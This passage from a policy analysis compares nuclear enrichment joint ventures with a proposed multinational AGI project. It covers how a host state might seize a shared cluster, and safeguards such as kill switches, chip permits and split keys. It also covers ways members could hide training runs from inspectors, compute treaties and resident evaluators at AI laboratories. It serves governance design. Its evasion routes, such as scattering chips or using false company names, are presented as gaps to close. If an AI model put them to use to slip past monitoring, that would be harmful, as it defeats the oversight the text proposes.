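(The first two rows assume waste with 0.3 per cent uranium-235, and the last assumes 20 per cent.) Real breakout would take longer, because the host would have to rearrange the machines or run the uranium through them several times. The IAEA group estimated that it would take a few months at an established plant. But a regional plant for ten reactors would have ten times the capacity of a plant for one, so a host can break out faster if the joint plant can supply more fuel.

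The last row shows why the negotiators care so much about Iran's stockpile. In June 2025 Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Even a small joint plant would be dangerous with that material in the country.

Foreign staff make secret misuse harder, but they do much less against open seizure, which the host does not need to hide. The founders could therefore welcome foreign engineers but still base the plant's size and uranium stockpile on Nephew and Clawson's assumption. For example, they could ship the product out every week and build no more capacity than their reactors need.

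They would also have to decide in advance how to respond. The IAEA group wanted joint ventures to define what counts as a violation, name who would rule on it and list the measures that partners could take at once. It also expected the IAEA, the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the United Nations Security Council to act. A joint AI venture would have only its partners to respond, unless its founders created counterparts to the other three.

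### Spreading the data centres

In MacAskill's design for Forethought, half of the computing power would be outside the United States. If the other eight founders divided that half equally, each would have a sixteenth of the total. No host could seize all the machines, so the other partners would still have some after a seizure.

This restrains a small host much more than it restrains the United States. The earlier formula for how far a smaller cluster falls behind a larger one gives a rough estimate of what each host could do with its own part. The estimate uses Ho's central estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress and assumes that the host keeps up with new methods.

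| Host's share of the project's computing power | How far its share alone would fall behind the full project |
|---|---|
| One-half | 2 months |
| One-quarter | 4 months |
| One-ninth | 7 months |
| One-sixteenth | 9 months |

With half the machines, the United States would be only about two months behind where the full project would have been, and it could also commandeer chips from its own companies. Its eight partners would have the other half and be in the same position, but only if they stayed united and had a usable copy of the model. Dividing the machines equally among all nine members would restrain every host, but the United States would be less likely to join.

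The technology for spreading the machines across several sites largely exists. Companies already train single models across several data centres, usually with one operator and very fast connections between them. Training across oceans is harder because the machines must exchange large amounts of data. The founders could keep each training run in one region and use the other sites for experiments and serving members, but then the host of the training site would have the newest model first.

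Spreading the sites also makes secrets harder to keep, because each new host brings another security service that might fail and another building that spies can enter. In the earlier model of leaks, every additional state with access to the secret added a 2 per cent yearly risk. Using nine sites therefore makes seizure harder but theft easier, unless most of them hold only encrypted weights.

### Switches that stop the machines

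MacAskill would give every founder a kill switch. The simplest version sends an order to cut the power or shut down the software. Data-centre operators can already do this remotely, but a host that controls the building can disconnect the cable that carries the order.

A more robust switch lets the chips run only while they hold a valid digital permit, which the founders renew every few days. If the host cuts the cable, no new permit arrives and the chips stop when the current one expires. With permits that last a week, a seized cluster would run for three and a half days on average. Shorter permits would stop it sooner, but would also make accidental shutdowns from ordinary network faults more likely.

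Engineers know how to issue and check such permits, but building the check into a chip so that its owner cannot remove it is much harder. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. A venture could instead add a locked controller to each server, but a host with time and good engineers might remove it. The founders would probably have to order special chips and trust the manufacturer and the country where it is based.

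They also have to choose how many leaders must agree to a shutdown. The next table assumes that each of nine founders has a 2 per cent chance per year of using the switch wrongly, through malice, error or hacking, and that after a real seizure, each of the eight others has only a 30 per cent chance of daring to use it.

| Founders needed | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance that the switch works after a seizure |
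|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 94% |
| Two | 1.3% | 74% |
| Three | 0.06% | 45% |

The probabilities are invented, and the second and third rows treat wrongful uses in the same year as simultaneous, so the real risk in those rows would be lower. Requiring two founders to use the switch together prevents most wrongful shutdowns and keeps most of the protection. It also makes the switch less useful for blackmail, since a government with a grievance would need a second founder's help. But allies that depend on the host for their defence may all hesitate for the same reason, and then even a switch that needs only one founder could fail.

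### Dividing the key to the weights

Encrypted model weights are useless without the key. The founders could each hold a piece of the key, with a fixed number of pieces needed to recover it and any fewer revealing nothing about it.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random line that starts at height 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives the holders the heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it starts at 7. One holder alone cannot, because lines from every possible starting height pass through a single point. MacAskill's rule of six out of nine uses a curve that takes six points to determine. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that leaks no hints.)

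This method dates from 1979 and is ready to use. It protects a stored copy of the weights very well, but a chip normally has to decrypt a model to run it. If troops arrive while the model is running, the machines will already contain the decrypted weights. This is probably the hardest problem for MacAskill's plan.

Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, can keep a model encrypted everywhere except in a protected part of the hardware. This protects well against a hacker or a dishonest technician, but less well against a government that has the chips in its own laboratory, because researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors they had physical access to.

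The founders could also split a running model between two countries, so that neither site has all the weights. Each word or part of a word the model produces would then require a round trip across the border. If a round trip takes 80 milliseconds, the model can produce at most about 12 of these a second for each user, which is tolerable for conversation but slow for AI agents working on long tasks. A host that seized one site would have an incomplete model, though it might be able to train a replacement for the missing part.

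Divided keys can also cause problems without a seizure. Four founders could keep the model locked to win a trade dispute, or a careless founder could lose its piece of the key. A host that copied the weights before they were encrypted would not need a key at all, so encryption has to start with the first training run.

### How long a seized cluster would stay useful

A host that seizes an enrichment plant can usually run it for years with little more than a supply of uranium. In a black-box plant, the host might be unable to repair the centrifuges, but a few months of operation could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, and that uranium does not become obsolete.

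A cluster depends more on foreign supplies, but it could still last for years if the host only wants to run the existing model. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and the host could not replace them, a cluster of 100,000 would still have 59,000 after five years and 35,000 after ten. A one-terabyte model fits on 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The host could therefore keep using the model itself long after it had too few chips to serve millions of users.

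Staying at the frontier is much harder. Like a venture that stops buying chips, the host would fall about five months further behind each year even if it learned every new method, and a full year further behind if it learned none. The United States would have its own researchers and companies to draw on, but a host without a frontier laboratory would lose most of the people who could train the next model when the foreign staff left.

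| | Enrichment plant | AI cluster with readable weights | AI cluster without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a dangerous product | Days to months | None | Months, and only with skilled staff |
| Effect of losing foreign staff | Repairs become difficult | Small at first | Severe for most hosts |
| Effect of losing foreign supplies | Small for years | Fewer users, then fewer improvements | The host falls behind while it is still training |
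| What partners can still do | Sanctions, or force before the first bomb | Very little about the existing model | Refuse chips, permits and keys |

If the host seizes an enrichment plant, the other partners may have some weeks to respond. Partners in an AI cluster have no time once the host gets readable weights, because the weights are the most dangerous product and they already exist. Permits and divided keys therefore have to work automatically, since a committee that met the next morning would be too late.

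### Does a shared site deter an attack?

Foreign staff may protect a site from attack by its host's enemies as well as from seizure by its host. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Bushehr power station was the only Iranian nuclear facility to escape attack in June 2025, partly because Russians worked there. The article suggested that China or Russia could join a Gulf consortium, giving Iran an informal guarantee against attack. It also predicted that the Gulf states would become guarantors of a deal, since bombing the plant would damage their investment.

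The Bushehr power station is weak evidence that a site's staff can protect it from attack. The attackers had good reasons to leave it alone whoever worked there, because it did not enrich uranium and bombing a working reactor can spread radiation across the Gulf. Neighbours can also become targets. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Iran retaliated against sites in several Gulf states.

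A capability meant to prevent an attack can provoke one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that Iran tried to use its closeness to a bomb as leverage and that this helped to provoke the strikes of June 2025. A joint AI project could frighten an excluded rival in the same way, especially if its members announced that they were about to get far ahead. MacAskill expects that some countries could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if the United States built AGI alone. Including those countries in the project would remove their reason to attack, but any country left out would still have one.

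Spreading the machines across several sites makes an attack less worthwhile. By the same formula as before, a strike that destroyed the American half of the project would set it back by about two months, as long as the remaining machines could work together. If all the machines were on one site and it was destroyed, the members would need perhaps 18 months to build another, as well as a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

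The foreign staff whose presence deters an enemy can become hostages if the site is seized, which would make their governments reluctant to use force. The founding agreement could let the partners withdraw their staff at the first sign of trouble, without a vote, and stop issuing permits as soon as the staff leave.

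## Detecting national programmes outside the venture

Foreign staff can watch a joint plant or cluster, but a member that wants to break its promise will probably do so elsewhere. Membership may even make a hidden programme harder to find, because the joint plant provides cover for it.

### How a joint plant hides a secret one

Suppose inspectors think there is a 5 per cent chance that a country has a secret enrichment plant. They take dust samples and find traces of enriched uranium, which they would find in 90 per cent of countries with a secret plant. If the country has no declared plant, the traces have few innocent explanations. Inspectors might find them in only 1 per cent of such countries without a secret plant, so the chance that this country has one jumps to 83 per cent. If the country hosts a joint plant, inspectors might find traces 80 per cent of the time anyway, and the chance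 rises only to about 6 per cent. (Traces enriched far above the joint plant's limit would still be strong evidence.)

A host can use the joint plant to explain the traces, the equipment and the trained staff. A member that only sends engineers to a plant abroad can explain their training but not a shipment of centrifuge parts, and a member that only receives fuel can explain very little. Putting black-box plants in countries that already have the technology therefore makes inspection easier as well as protecting secrets.

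The IAEA group gave safeguards two main tasks, detecting the diversion of material from declared plants and detecting undeclared plants built with technology from the declared programme. The basic inspection agreement mainly helps with diversion. Inspectors need the 1997 Additional Protocol to find undeclared plants. A state that accepts it must also report related research and manufacturing, and let inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material. The group thought years of such inspections could provide credible assurance that a state was hiding nothing.

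The group called joint ventures a complement to safeguards and export controls, which it considered the main technical barriers to proliferation. Foreign engineers add oversight at the joint plant, so the IAEA might need to inspect that plant less. But the engineers have no right to search the rest of the country. The group therefore listed full safeguards among the possible conditions of membership, along with a promise to ban enrichment elsewhere on the member's territory.

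An AI venture would have no existing inspectorate to rely on. A member that hosted part of the joint cluster could secretly train a forbidden model on the declared machines, so it might not need a second site. Training also leaves no residue like uranium dust, and the operator can delete the files and logs before inspectors arrive.

### Writing a promise that inspectors can check

A ban on enrichment outside the joint plant is fairly clear, but a ban on frontier training outside the joint laboratory is not, because many companies train models and the frontier keeps moving. Two proposals show what a usable rule might contain.

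Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to halt progress towards AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes a full draft treaty. Belfield would instead let frontier training continue under common standards, which an International AI Agency would set and monitor. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would deny the best chips to countries that did not meet the standards.

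| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed from 10²² | Notification and safety checks from about 10²⁶, perhaps approval later |
| Chips covered | Every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | State-of-the-art AI chips, especially in large clusters |
| Leading members | The United States and China | The United States and its allies, probably without China |
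| Inspection | Continuous monitoring at declared sites, plus up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country | Remote checks first, random audits and visits later |
| Main penalty | Sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force | No more advanced chips |

A limit on compute has to specify which training counts. Scher and colleagues set a separate cap of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. The cap would be strict, since turning DeepSeek's V3 into the R1 reasoning model took about 2 × 10²³ operations, twice the cap, if DeepSeek's chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. But their draft does not make clear whether inspectors would count the operations a model uses to generate practice answers, which can be a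 large part of this further training.

The promise must also cover research. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on more efficient training, training across scattered machines, new kinds of AI and better chips, but leave applications such as medical diagnosis free. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This is conceivable for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, but the wider field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences.

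A joint venture could demand much less of its members, limiting only large training runs. They would keep their universities and companies, which matters to bridge powers whose main asset is talent. The drawback is that their research would keep making small clusters more capable.

Rented machines create another gap, because a member that promises only to control chips on its own territory can still let its companies train abroad. Scher and colleagues would hold every country involved responsible, even when a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. For a joint venture, the simplest rule would cover all large training runs on a member's territory and all those its government or companies carry out elsewhere.

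### Finding the chips

Inspectors could start with sales records. Belfield thinks a basic registry of advanced chips would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have its own number, and the last registered holder would be responsible if the chip disappeared.

Auditors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of a country's 100,000 registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 0.1 per cent were missing, auditors would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. They could also test a chip's location by sending it a coded request and timing the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within five milliseconds must be less than 750 kilometres from the sender.

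A registry of new chips would miss those already in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so they also want governments to trace past sales, interview technicians and protect whistleblowers.

Large clusters are also visible from outside. The next table extends figures from Scher and colleagues to higher training limits, including the limit of 10²⁷ operations in MacAskill's design. It assumes the chips use low-precision arithmetic and run at half their top speed, a faster rate than the one used in the earlier estimate for a joint cluster.

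| H100 equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁷ | Power for the chips alone | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months | 70 megawatts | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years | 7 megawatts | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years | 700 kilowatts | Sometimes |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | 320 years | 70 kilowatts | No |
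| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years | 11 kilowatts | No |

A high limit on operations is much easier to enforce than a low one. A member would need about 100,000 chips to exceed 10²⁷ operations within four months, and satellites and electricity records would probably reveal them. It would need only 100 chips to exceed 10²⁴ operations in the same time, and these would fit in an ordinary building.

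Inspectors who find a cluster still need to know what it is being used for. Belfield suggests sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The test does not show the auditor what the work contains. Scher and colleagues would have operators declare each task, then repeat a sample to see whether the results match. They would also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Such a limit would suit a venture whose members use their own clusters only to run models.

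On-site inspection will probably come last. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed its model for full inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. In the 1990s the American drug industry opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have similar fears, so Belfield would limit visits to the largest clusters and to a few randomly chosen chips or racks.

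Scher and colleagues are more demanding, but their treaty would initially let the United States and China each block surprise inspections of its own sites. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council has approved the visit by consensus, and those two countries would be the council's only initial members. A joint venture could instead follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A country given 24 hours' notice could still easily delete a model, though it could not empty a large data centre.

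### Efficient training, scattered chips and outsiders

To keep the same capability out of reach as algorithms improve, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to 10²⁴ in three years at Ho's central rate, or in just over six years at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use. By then, satellites would no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to look for clusters of 100 chips. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

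A member could also scatter its chips. Under the MIRI draft, a hundred sites with 16 H100s each would escape registration if they were unconnected. If they worked together perfectly, they could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week, though slow connections would make this take longer. The draft counts chips that share a task as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have trouble finding them. The same sites would need 20 years to reach 10²⁷, so scattering is a much smaller problem for a venture with a high limit.

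Even willing governments may not find every small cluster on time. The MIRI draft requires countries to register all clusters above 16 H100 equivalents within 120 days, but its own timetable projects that the smallest of these will take until the second year.

Countries outside the agreement are the hardest problem, because they have made no commitments and need not admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next country might need a couple of years. Under their draft agreement, members would deny outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment and, if that failed, could attack the outsiders' data centres.

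Scher and colleagues include pooled resources among the early steps towards their treaty, which would let countries benefit from AI without running fully independent programmes. A joint cluster could also help inspectors, because a member that gets its computing time there has fewer innocent reasons to build a large cluster at home.

### What the American rule on rented chips covers

A working rule on rented machines has existed since 19 November 2026, but it enforces American export policy, and no country has promised anything in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had long restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In May, BIS (2026) told exporters that they also needed licences to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. According to BIS (2026), the November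 rule aims to stop them from using this remote access to get round the controls.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than the computing power of about 758 H100s to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. Linked data centres count as one, and the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government fears diversion, though some American-owned customers are exempt.

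At the speeds in the table, 758 H100s would take about 15 days to reach 10²⁴ operations and just over four years to reach 10²⁶. The limit therefore allows small models and adaptation but not frontier training. A company could rent smaller amounts of compute from several unconnected operators, although the rule might treat those operators as linked once they worked on the same training run.

The rule shows that a government can define remote access by where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it rents. But the rule depends on what suppliers know about their customers, so a customer could evade it by using a false company name. It also does not distinguish running a hospital's software from a forbidden training run. A joint venture could use the same definition to decide which rentals members must report, then check what the largest customers are doing.

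### Inspectors without joint ownership

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading American AI laboratories, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

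Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Similar arrangements may spread, because Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

The first results show both the value and the limits of this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative because it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders could not judge whether the evaluators had chosen the right one. METR also disagreed publicly with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"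 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Like a black box, Anthropic's redactions let outsiders learn the conclusion without learning how to copy the work, but they had to trust the evaluators. A treaty could give governments more of the evidence in a confidential report, though more people would then see it.

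In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The criticism appeared before METR's November reports, which show that it can disagree openly, but the point about authority still holds. By contrast, American law puts two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear power station, and the owner cannot remove them.

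Inspectors spread far fewer secrets than partners do. In the earlier model of leaks, a national programme has a 6.8 per cent chance of a complete leak each year. Adding six evaluators in the same country raises this to 7.1 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if three countries share everything. The risk would be higher if the inspectors came from other countries and took secrets home.

| What a foreign government wants | Evaluators invited by the company | Inspectors with treaty powers | Joint ownership |
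|---|---|---|---|
| To know what the laboratory is doing | Conclusions, but not all the evidence | Yes, within agreed secrecy rules | Yes, if its staff have access |
| To stop a dangerous training run | No | Only if the treaty allows it | Through its vote |
| A reliable supply of models | No | No | Yes, with guarantees outside the host |
| To find a hidden programme elsewhere | No | Only with a right to search | No |

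Resident inspectors could do for governments what joint staff would do only if they had a legal right of entry, funding that the laboratory did not control and a duty to report to every member. They would also need protection from dismissal by the company or its host government. The United States and China, which each have frontier laboratories and worry about the other's, could exchange inspectors on these terms without pooling any technology. Inspection would give a bridge power more information about the models it depends on, but would not make its access to them more secure.
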